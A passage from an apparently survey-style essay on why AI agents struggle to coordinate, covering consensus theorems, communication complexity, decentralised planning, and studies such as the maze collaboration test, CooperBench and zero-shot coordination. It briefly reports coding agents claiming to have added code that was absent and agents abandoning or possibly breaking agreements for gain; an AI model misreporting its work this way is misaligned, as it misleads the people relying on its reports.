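Next, Fischer and colleagues show that an undecided group can stay undecided. They prove that any waiting message can be delivered, after some delay, with both outcomes still open. Otherwise there would be a point at which delivering the message immediately leads to 0, but delivering it after one more step leads to 1. If that extra step happens at a different process, the order of the two events makes no difference, so the two orders cannot lead to different results. If it happens at the same process, suppose that process stops responding. The others must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But it may only be slow, and both outcomes would still be possible when it resumed, which contradicts their decision. Repeating this for each message in turn delivers all of them and leaves the group undecided forever.

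kirancodes summarises the theorem as a choice of two from safety, liveness and fault tolerance, where safety means never reaching a bad result and liveness means eventually reaching one. That is a fair slogan, but it may suggest that agreement usually fails, when the theorem only excludes a guarantee covering every possible run. Fischer and colleagues themselves wrote that their result does not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice.

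Timeouts are the usual remedy, and they work if delays eventually stay within some bound, a condition called partial synchrony. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the same division to agents. Its rule that two agents never commit to incompatible acts holds without any assumption about timing, but its guarantee that every agent eventually commits or gives up requires one. A well-designed procedure can therefore prevent the factory and the supplier from committing to different days, but it will sometimes leave them without an agreed day.

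The buyer's agent could also try to find out whether its partner is still running. kirancodes cites Chandra and Toueg's theorem that even an unreliable crash detector can make consensus possible, and suggests that coding agents on one machine could check the list of running programs. An agent stuck in an endless loop would still appear on that list. The buyer's agent also cannot make this check, because it cannot see what is running on the supplier's computers.

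A third remedy is randomness. Procedures in which stuck processes toss coins can reach a decision with probability 1, so endless runs remain possible but have probability 0. Language models already behave unpredictably. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) warns that repeated requests may return different answers even at a temperature setting of zero, which is meant to make a model pick the most likely text. But this accidental variation can't replace a coin toss at the right point in a procedure.

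Better models can help design such procedures. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses coding agents to discover new consensus protocols. This fits kirancodes's prediction that smarter agents will make coordination easier without removing the limits.

### The cost of an answer in bits

Communication complexity measures how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem. The standard model, as *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (2008) describes it, gives both parties unlimited computing power and counts only the bits they exchange, so more intelligence cannot lower the minimum number of bits.

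Suppose the buyer's and supplier's agents each hold a parts list of n bits and need to know for certain whether the lists are identical. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so there are 2ⁿ cases in which the lists match. If the agents exchange fewer than n bits, two of these cases must produce the same conversation, say the one where both hold list x and the one where both hold list y. If one agent instead holds x and the other holds y, each responds as it did before, so the same conversation takes place and the agents wrongly conclude that their lists match. Certainty therefore takes at least n bits, as many as sending the whole list, and n+1 if both agents must learn the answer.

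Agents that accept a tiny chance of error can compare their lists by exchanging only about log n bits. In a method that *An Introduction to Quantum Complexity Theory* describes, each agent treats its list as the coefficients of a polynomial over a finite set of numbers. One agent picks a random number t from the set and sends it with the value of its polynomial at t. The other evaluates its own polynomial at t and compares the two values. Two different polynomials of degree below n agree at fewer than n points, so if the set is large, a random t almost always exposes a difference. For a one-megabyte list, which is eight million bits, two 64-bit numbers are enough to keep the risk of error below one in a trillion. If the agents already share a source of random numbers, the number of bits they must exchange no longer grows with n, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015)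 explains.

Equality is an unusually favourable case. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) observes that remarkably few natural problems show such a large gap between the bits needed for certainty and for near-certainty. For example, finding a day when both companies are free takes n bits for certainty if their calendars cover n days. For a year that is 365 bits, or about 46 characters of text, so the bound hardly matters for arranging a delivery. It matters when each agent holds a large share of the data and the answer depends on most of it, as can happen in Silo-Bench, a test in which information is divided among agents.

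### Planning for two agents at once

Agents that cannot talk constantly must plan what each will do between messages. The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the delivery |
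|---|---|---|
| I | The agents | The buyer's and the supplier's agents |
| S | Possible states of the world | Where the lorry is, whether the bay is free |
| A | Each agent's actions | Dispatch, wait, reserve the bay |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions | The chance that a dispatched lorry arrives on time |
| R | A reward that all agents share | A completed delivery, less its costs |
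| Ω | What each agent can observe | The supplier sees the lorry, the factory sees the bay |
| O | Probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state | The chance that a tracker reports the right place |

Each agent needs a policy, which assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might make. The planning problem is to decide whether some pair of policies earns an expected total reward of at least K within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

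The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. If each agent has two actions and two possible observations, a three-step policy must choose an action for each of seven histories, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 policies and the pair has 16,384 combinations. A five-step policy covers 31 histories, which gives the pair about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, journal version 2002) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents and a finite horizon. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Planning for one agent with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete,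 which most computer scientists believe to be easier.

The proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard, covering a huge grid with tiles whose edges must match, and turns it into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The pair loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are neighbours and the tiles' edges don't match. The agents can avoid every penalty only if their policies encode a correct tiling of the whole grid. So a method that solved all such planning problems quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

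This result describes the worst case, and many real tasks have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose observations together reveal the full state. If neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the world or what it observes, the problem is only NP-complete, and with one shared goal and equal costs it is solvable in polynomial time. The delivery agents can also use a good plan instead of the best one. If they could pool all their observations at no cost, they would face the easier single-agent problem, but confidentiality may prevent that. The model also assumes that a planner chooses both policies in advance. Separately built agents have no such planner, which is why zero-shot coordination is a separate problem.

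### Which assumptions real agents meet

Messages between agents sometimes go missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists faults that can affect agent systems, including network delay and loss, timeouts, undelivered messages and expired context. Internet software resends lost packets, but a message that reaches the supplier's server may not reach its model.

Delays are long and hard to predict, since an agent may not read a message until it has finished reasoning or a tool has returned a result. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) found that one call to a model typically took about 20 seconds, and that teams generally succeeded less often when the game kept running during those calls. But the 1985 theorem assumes that delays have no upper limit, which is too pessimistic for ordinary trade. A factory that needs an answer by evening can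 set a deadline of an hour and telephone the supplier if nothing comes.

Agents also violate another of the theorem's assumptions, that decisions are final, and this violation is less helpful. Language-model agents can reopen a question they seemed to have settled, and *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues that a group therefore needs a way to distinguish a stable agreement from a momentary coincidence of views. kirancodes has often seen one coding agent reverse another's design choice and the other then restore it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, also sees agents as a distributed-systems problem but concedes that the match is inexact, partly because agents' errors concern meaning.

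The difference matters for another theorem that kirancodes cites, on Byzantine faults, in which a participant may behave in any way, including lying. If all machines can message each other directly and in step, they can guarantee agreement despite B such participants only if the group has at least 3B+1 members. kirancodes treats an agent that misreads its prompt as Byzantine and concludes that the theorem sets a hard limit on how many misreadings a team can tolerate. This conclusion is too strong, because the limit applies to the worst possible behaviour. An agent that has honestly misunderstood a request will probably show the same mistake to every other agent, and a failed test may reveal it.

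### Agents that had to agree on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a very simple consensus task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any number. In every round, all agents saw each other's proposals and short justifications, proposed again and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and every agent then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

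Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present, when there were none, cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These failures were avoidable, unlike those the theorems predict. The network delivered every message on time and no agent was designed to crash, so the agents could have agreed every time by adopting the lowest number proposed in the first round. Most failed runs ended in deadlock, which resembles the endless indecision of the 1985 theorem, but the agents had the information they needed to avoid it.

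Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested hostile agents against the Byzantine limit. Fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model had to agree on a number while saboteurs tried to prevent agreement. With two saboteurs, the group of 17 was far larger than the required minimum of seven, yet the honest agents agreed in only 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the temperature setting. The researchers then added a filter from the classical theory, which removes the highest and lowest proposals before the models see them. Agreement rose to 100% at all three temperature settings, with ten runs at each. The saboteurs had instructions to push towards extreme values, which the filter removes, so subtler saboteurs might still succeed. Even so, the theory was more useful here for providing working procedures than for explaining failure.

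Both experiments used small models. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared seven models, including the much stronger ChatGPT 5.6-sol, in a game with competing incentives. The open models reached consensus only if they could message the whole group or if a majority favoured one option from the start. ChatGPT 5.6-sol could reach consensus by messaging only its neighbours, because it told them more about what its other neighbours were doing. Without any messages, it could often reach consensus by following the majority, but it never succeeded on a network of tight clusters joined by few links, where an agent sees mostly its own cluster and the local majority may differ from the majority of the whole group.

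## The case that agents are poor collaborators

Most of the groups of agents that Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked to agree on a number failed, although nothing prevented them from agreeing. Some researchers conclude that models learn in training to solve problems alone or to help a person, and that working with another agent is a separate skill that developers will have to train. Hao Zhu, who co-led one of the main studies, says in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that models are "trained not to use language in a social manner".

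Researchers test this view by comparing one agent's success on a task with that of two agents sharing the same task. The drop in success is called the coordination gap. If a model can do the whole task alone but two copies of it fail when they each take half, the difficulty of the task does not explain the failure.

### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Walls fill about 30% of the cells, and the solution usually takes seven to nine steps. Two agents each receive a text map with question marks over roughly half of the cells, but together the maps show the whole maze. The agents alternate messages, for at most 50 turns. They move one cell at a time, and only when both agree. They may write whatever they like, apart from a set phrase for announcing that they have reached the goal.

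Each model attempted the mazes alone with the complete map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of itself, with one half-map each. Comparing the two solo conditions shows how much of any drop in performance comes from combining the maps rather than from working with another agent.

The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75. A pair that ends farther from the goal than it started scores below zero.

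With the complete map, half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse in pairs. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, tended to lose the most. The results for pairs of identical models varied widely:

| Model | Average score in pairs | Mazes fully solved in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
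| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Size does not explain the differences, since grok-3-mini did far better than the larger grok-3. The gap nearly disappeared for gpt-5, whose few recorded failures came from grading software that could not parse its notation.

### When (1,2) means two different cells

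Many of the weaker pairs failed at grounding, that is, checking that both partners meant the same thing. People constantly check this, for example by repeating a delivery date back to the person who proposed it. Pairs working on a maze need to check because they can name a cell in several equally good ways.

Davidson and colleagues give an example in which two copies of grok-3 start in the top left corner. The first agent names cells by row and then column without saying so, while the second names them by column and then row.

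| Cell | True content | First agent's map | Second agent's map | First agent's name for it | Second agent's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Path | Path | Hidden | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| Below the start | Wall | Hidden | Wall | (2,1) | (1,2) |

The open path is to the agents' right, and there is a wall below them. The first agent correctly proposes moving right, to (1,2), but also lists (2,1) as open, although that cell is hidden on its map. The second agent sees a wall at what it calls (1,2), so it objects and suggests going down to (2,1) instead, trusting the first agent's report that this cell is open. The first agent then accepts that (1,2) must be a wall, "even though it appears as a path on mine", and calls the move down safe.

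The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in either notation, so the opening messages did not expose the difference. One question about which number came first would have exposed it. The two meanings of "Thursday" in the delivery example caused the same kind of error. The first agent had also misread its own map, so grounding was not the only problem here.

Stronger models tended to prevent such confusion from the beginning. In one conversation, o3 began by stating that the top left cell was row 0, column 0. It listed the contents of every cell on its map and asked about the two cells next to the start. In another, gpt-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but described only its immediate surroundings and did not propose a way to name cells.

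To measure grounding, Davidson and colleagues had language models label conversations from 53 pairings. An agent earned one point each for establishing the start and goal, sharing its map, and trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points for merging the maps at the outset, or one for merging them gradually. Dividing the total by eight gave a grounding score between 0 and 1, which correlated with success in the maze at 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 in the maze, against 0.47 for those that worked out their route as they went. But planning ahead had no measurable benefit without grounding, presumably because agents with only half the map largely had to guess the route.

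A correlation cannot show that grounding causes success, since a stronger model might be better at both. The researchers adjusted for the models' strength and still warned against inferring causation. Experiments that changed only the opening of a conversation provide better evidence.

### The first message

When o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair solved 52% of the mazes if o3 spoke first and 31% if gpt-4.1-mini did. The second speaker tended to copy the first. o3 sent its full map when it opened, but when gpt-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 did not send the map and looked only a step or two ahead. The order also mattered when the two models came from different developers. xAI's grok-3-mini and OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 0.82 when grok-3-mini began and 0.66 when gpt-4.1 did.

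Pairing models from different developers sometimes lowered scores and sometimes raised them. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini scored about 0.3 together, slightly less than either scored with a copy of itself. But claude-sonnet-4, which scored 0.48 with a copy of itself, scored 0.86 with Google's gemini-2.5-flash when gemini-2.5-flash started the exchange.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 start a conversation with a weaker model, and replaced o3 with a second copy of that model after two, four, six or eight turns. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The message supplied a way to name cells and a common starting point. It could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze. In the reverse experiment, two copies of the weaker model began and o3 later replaced one of them.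 The longer the copies had talked before o3 joined, the less o3 helped.

So the weaker models could use a good scheme for describing the maze once they had one, but often failed to set one up. That is a narrower weakness than being unable to collaborate, and a company might fix it cheaply by having a strong model write the first message.

### Two features, one program

Programming is a more realistic test because agents already do so much of it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. Each agent works in its own copy of the code and cannot see the other's copy or assignment. They can exchange messages at any time, and each may take up to 100 actions. Software then merges their changes and runs both features' tests on the result, and the pair succeeds only if every test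 passes.

The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote combined solutions to confirm that the features could coexist. But most pairs of features affect the same parts of the code, and even the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted in 77% of tasks. For comparison, a single agent received both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative fall |
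|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two leading models succeeded 25% of the time in pairs, about half their solo rate. Their abstract gives an average loss of 30% across all five models, but the counts in their appendix imply a larger one. The models had 1,039 successes alone and 558 in pairs, a fall of 46%. An analysis that gives equal weight to each level of difficulty puts the loss at 41%. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Pairs had little trouble with the easiest tasks, and on the hardest even a single agent usually failed.

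To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it were not. In one run, both agents described their plans for a shared file, but the first then wrote its part as though the second's code would not exist. This resembles the problem of working out what a partner intends, except that here the partner had announced it.
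- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The merged program contained no such check.
- **Poor communication (26%).** One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both went ahead on their own assumptions.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to be confident about the order. Failing to exchange information was only part of the problem. In most of these runs, an agent either had the information it needed and did not act on it, or did not do what it had said it would.

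### Fewer conflicts, no more successes

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the messaging tool, and the pairs did about as well. Averaged over the five models, pairs succeeded in 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without, although some models used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate.

With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks when they could exchange messages and 13.9% when they could not. When an ordinary merge fails, CooperBench tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. After these repairs, GPT-5's success rate was 27.9% with or without messages. Many of the conflicts the agents avoided by talking were therefore ones that software could have resolved.

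Most of the remaining failures were about what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list. The first was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly left case sensitivity off by default. The second added the same option to its own copy and reported that it was on. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed the task.

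Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which is agreement about where to edit, from semantic coordination, which is agreement about what the code should do. The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. When one agent sent a plan in the first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. The equivalent for the factory and the supplier would be to agree on who books the lorry and who books the loading bay without checking that they mean the same pallet.

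### Agreements that agents forget

Two agents that misunderstand each other can still succeed if they notice and repair the error. Neither the mazes nor the coding tasks gave a pair a second attempt. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) therefore uses a game with four rounds. Two agents buy resources from a common stock to complete private projects. A project might earn 50 points for three units of wood and two of stone. In each round, each agent can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases simultaneously. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the stock, both get nothing.

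The researchers kept only scenarios that each of their three models could solve alone when it knew both sides' projects. They also varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the fully compatible scenarios, each agent could earn its maximum without reducing the other's, so they had no reason to compete. Pairs of GPT-5 mini reached the best joint result in 87% of those rounds, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79%, and pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash in 44%.

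Agents usually corrected failures they could see. They almost never repeated an allocation that exceeded the stock, and 83% of the rounds after such a failure earned points. They were worse at improving on a mediocre result. When an allocation had worked but a better one existed, and the scenario stayed the same, pairs repeated it 29% of the time, which Yao and colleagues call stubborn anchoring. Some pairs also split a resource equally although their projects needed different amounts, so they did not have to explain their needs.

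Other failures followed an apparent agreement. An agent would propose a division, get its partner's consent, and then calculate a new purchase without referring to the proposal. A language model used to label the conversations identified abandoned agreements in 42% of the rounds where the pair exceeded the stock, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. Where goals conflicted, an agent may also have broken an agreement for gain, and the study does not fully separate that from forgetting.

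Communication was very valuable in this game, unlike in CooperBench. When goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18% without. Perhaps this is because agents can settle a purchase completely by sending a few numbers, while a coding feature involves many decisions that they don't think to mention.

### Better messages, less progress

In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) found a case where clearer messages did not produce better teamwork, although *The Collaboration Gap* suggests that they do. Three agents called directors each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks. A fourth agent, the builder, sees only the current construction and the directors' messages, and adds or removes one block per turn. The researchers tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder.

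Language models graded the directors' private reasoning and public messages. The seven proprietary models scored higher than the eight open ones on both, at 0.83 against 0.66 for reasoning and 0.64 against 0.50 for messages. Yet the proprietary models' teams made less progress after 20 turns, averaging 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the open models' teams averaged 0.53. The team with Google's Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress, at 0.68, but the small open model Mistral-7B reached 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.29.

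Nath and colleagues trace much of this to corrections. A director that pays close attention to its own side notices errors that the others cannot see and asks the builder to remove blocks. When several directors ask for different blocks to be removed at once, the builder spends its turns taking the structure apart. The excess of removals statistically accounted for 61% of the variation in progress between models. A turn's success depended less on the quality of each message than on whether the builder could tell from the messages together what to do.

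However, the experiment's setup may reward directors for saying little. The researchers offered the builder up to five moves that they had already verified as progress, so that its own mistakes would not obscure the directors' contribution. A builder that receives vague instructions can pick one of these moves, while detailed requests for removals may lead it away from them. The results are still good evidence that a team can do badly even when its members write well, but they are weaker evidence that the stronger models are worse collaborators in general.

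### Tools, prompts or skill?

The maze study has several controls against the objection that these experiments measure awkward software and badly written instructions. Most conversations ended within 20 to 40 short messages, well within the models' capacity, and failures rarely came from running out of turns. The instructions told each model that its partner was another agent, since models tend to defer to human users. Regrading a sample with other models gave similar results. The grader wrongly failed some runs, including those in which two copies of claude-sonnet-4 split up to explore separately, but such cases were too rare to explain the gap found in almost every model.

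The comparison was still not entirely even, so some of the measured gap may come from the game's rules. A model working alone could review its route before submitting it, whereas a pair's move took effect as soon as both agreed, and stepping into a wall ended the game. All the agents were also told to hurry because the game was timed, although pairs needed time to check what each other meant.

CooperBench reports that repeatedly revising the prompt in response to failures brought only marginal improvement. But the final prompt focuses on preventing merge conflicts, with instructions to specify exact line numbers, and includes much less about agreeing on how the features should behave. The prompt may therefore partly explain why the agents neglected semantic coordination.

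The separate workspaces are also a handicap, because human programmers can usually read each other's code before merging it. The agents could have checked each other's code by pasting the relevant lines into messages, but Khatua and colleagues did not test whether shared access would have closed the gap. This matters less for agents with different principals, since they often have no such access anyway.

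Yao and colleagues test most directly whether missing information explains agents' poor coordination. They gave one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, instructions that described both agents' projects, so neither had to discover the other's needs. The pair's earnings rose from 80% to 85% of the best possible, but the agents did not find the best joint plan more often. They abandoned agreements about as often as before, and stubborn anchoring doubled. Missing information therefore explains some of the shortfall, but much of the rest comes from how the agents agree on a plan and carry it out.

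According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers think the problem can be solved by training that rewards coordination, but not by better prompts. None of the four studies tested such training. Two results from the mazes also count against the claim. A single well-written opening message, which works much like a better prompt, made weak pairs considerably stronger. And gpt-5 solved nearly every maze when paired with a copy of itself, which suggests that general improvements in models may bring at least some coordination skill without separate training.

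## The case for conventions agreed before agents meet

The two grok-3 agents in the maze got lost partly because they named the cells differently. Researchers in zero-shot coordination think such mismatches explain much of the trouble between separately built agents. Zero-shot coordination means acting well with an independently made partner at the first meeting, with no earlier communication or joint training. Agents cannot always settle their differences by asking each other. Two driverless cars at a narrow gap may have no way to communicate, and the delivery agents have none once their connection drops. These researchers therefore want developers to agree in advance on how their agents will choose.

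Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning rule several companies should agree on if their agents will meet in situations nobody can foresee, such as driverless cars in unfamiliar traffic. A learning rule is a procedure that takes any task and produces a strategy for it. The companies may share the rule, but each runs it alone, and they cannot compare the resulting strategies before their agents meet.

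### Nine good levers and one slightly worse

In the lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players share no names or numbers for the levers, so they cannot tell the nine better ones apart.

A player who wants the full point has to pick one of the nine levers at random. If the partner does the same, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both players can find it without help, and they earn 0.9 if both pull it.

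The players could also hedge. If each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the nine, the expected payoff is:

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 when p is 0. It dips slightly as p rises and then climbs to 0.9 when p is 1, so always pulling the 0.9 lever is better than choosing any lower value of p. Neither player gains by deviating, because a player who pulls any other lever while the partner pulls this one earns nothing.

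Self-play leads agents away from this answer. Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the levers worth 1 point, and then have no reason to try the tenth. Hu and colleagues found that, over 30 training runs, self-play agents earned the full point with their training partners but could not coordinate with agents from other runs.

The delivery could also have an option like the 0.9 lever. Suppose the connection drops before the agents choose between Tuesday and Thursday, but both know of a public depot that will hold the pallet for a small fee. Using the depot ensures that the delivery succeeds, while guessing a day would give them only a half chance of matching.

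### Training with shuffled labels

Hu and colleagues' learning rule, other-play, looks for strategies that still work if the partner has labelled everything differently. It chooses the pair of strategies π = (π¹, π²) that solves:

π\* = argmax E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

J is the expected total reward when the first agent follows one strategy and the second follows the other. Each φ is a relabelling of the task's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, and Φ is the set of all such relabellings. E is the average over these relabellings. Self-play instead maximises J(π¹, π²), with no relabelling.

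In the lever game, Φ contains every way of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1. If both agents always pull the third lever, they earn 1 in self-play. After a shuffle, the partner's third lever could be any of the nine, so the strategy earns only 1/9 on average in other-play. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9. In practice, the training software gives each agent the same task with the labels shuffled independently at random.

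Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and depend on a limited supply of hints about colour and rank. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so other-play used colour swaps as its relabellings. Agents from a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised that score to 17.65 without other-play and to 22.07 with it.

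Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each type of agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Other-play requires developers to specify which relabellings leave the task unchanged, and it does not prevent agents from learning private codes that work under every relabelling. One Hanabi agent gave a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so shuffling the colours did not affect the code.

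### Ignoring what a partner might have meant

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a method that also blocks such codes. Suppose a Hanabi player is given a hint that one of its cards is green. If the players have a convention of giving colour hints only for playable cards, the hint also means "play this". Off-belief learning trains an agent to use only the hint's literal content, by having it assume that its partner's past actions were random. A random partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond that literal content.

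The agent does not assume that its partner will act randomly in future. If π₀ is the random strategy and π₁ the one the agent is learning, the value of a history h, meaning everything the agent has seen and done, is:

V(h) = Σ P(w | h, π₀) × V(w, π₁)

The sum runs over every situation w that the agent might be in. P(w | h, π₀) is the probability of w if everyone has acted randomly so far, and V(w, π₁) is the expected reward from w if everyone follows π₁ from then on.

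The researchers illustrated the method with a game that was later used to test language models. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. The two share all gains and losses.

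If the pair had agreed that a lit bulb means "cat", they would earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, Bob is as likely to misread the light as to read it correctly, so signalling averages (10 − 10)/2 = 0. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

Off-belief learning finds this answer by working backwards. Bob treats the light as random, so guessing is worth 0 to him and he takes the 0.5. Alice expects this, so signalling is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5. If she had also expected Bob's next move to be random, she would have ended the game for 1 point, because showing him the animal would have been useless.

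This backward reasoning also explains why separate developers arrive at the same strategy. In a game of limited length where players take turns, the values of the last moves determine the best choice there, which determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is unique once developers agree on the starting strategy and on a setting for how sharply the agent favours better actions.

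They can then repeat the process. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as those of a level 1 agent, level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. This brings back some inferences about what a partner meant, but every developer's agents should make the same ones. The average Hanabi scores were:

| Training method | With its training partner | With an agent from another run | With an agent trained to imitate people |
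|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different network design, so their row is only roughly comparable. The guarantee of a unique strategy also fails when players move simultaneously. In a one-step game such as the lever game, off-belief learning is identical to self-play. Developers can avoid this by treating the moves as sequential, but the order they choose may change the strategy.

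Later methods have closed most of the remaining gap in Hanabi. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best zero-shot methods now score above 24, while experienced people score above 20. The strongest language-model agents average about 15, even with lenient scoring and software that makes some of the deductions for them.

A drop in score shows only that a convention exists, so researchers have also started to identify the conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calculates what a Hanabi player could infer from the literal content of hints alone. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) looks for situations in which players do better than such a calculation predicts. On the conventions that people and off-belief agents share, level 5 agents were not significantly closer to people than level 2 agents were, so extra levels of reasoning did not make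 those conventions noticeably more humanlike.

### Language models and the light bulb

Language models learn from human writing, so they might already share enough conventions to coordinate without a special learning rule. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small two-player games, including the light bulb game, which they call Cat & Dog. Text agents chose each move during play, while code agents wrote a program in advance that could play either role. The researchers explained in the prompts that the aim was to score well with independently made partners.

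In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. In its written reasoning, Gemini acknowledged that neither signal was inherently better and that removing the wall was safe. It then reasoned that "light on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, and chose to try for the full 10 points. GPT-5.2 reasoned that someone who turns on a light is giving a warning, so "the natural convention" was that a lit bulb meant a dog. It guessed dog without considering the option of declining, and the pair lost 10 points.

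Signalling makes sense if Alice is confident enough that Bob will read the light her way. If she thinks the probability of this is q, a signal is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which exceeds the guaranteed 5 only if q is above 75%. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit bulb to mean the cat, so it did well with copies of itself, but it had no good reason to be that confident about another company's model.

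Other models' signals often carried no information. When the researchers put each model in Alice's position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall when playing Alice and declined to guess when playing Bob. Their behaviour is relevant to whether greater capability helps coordination.

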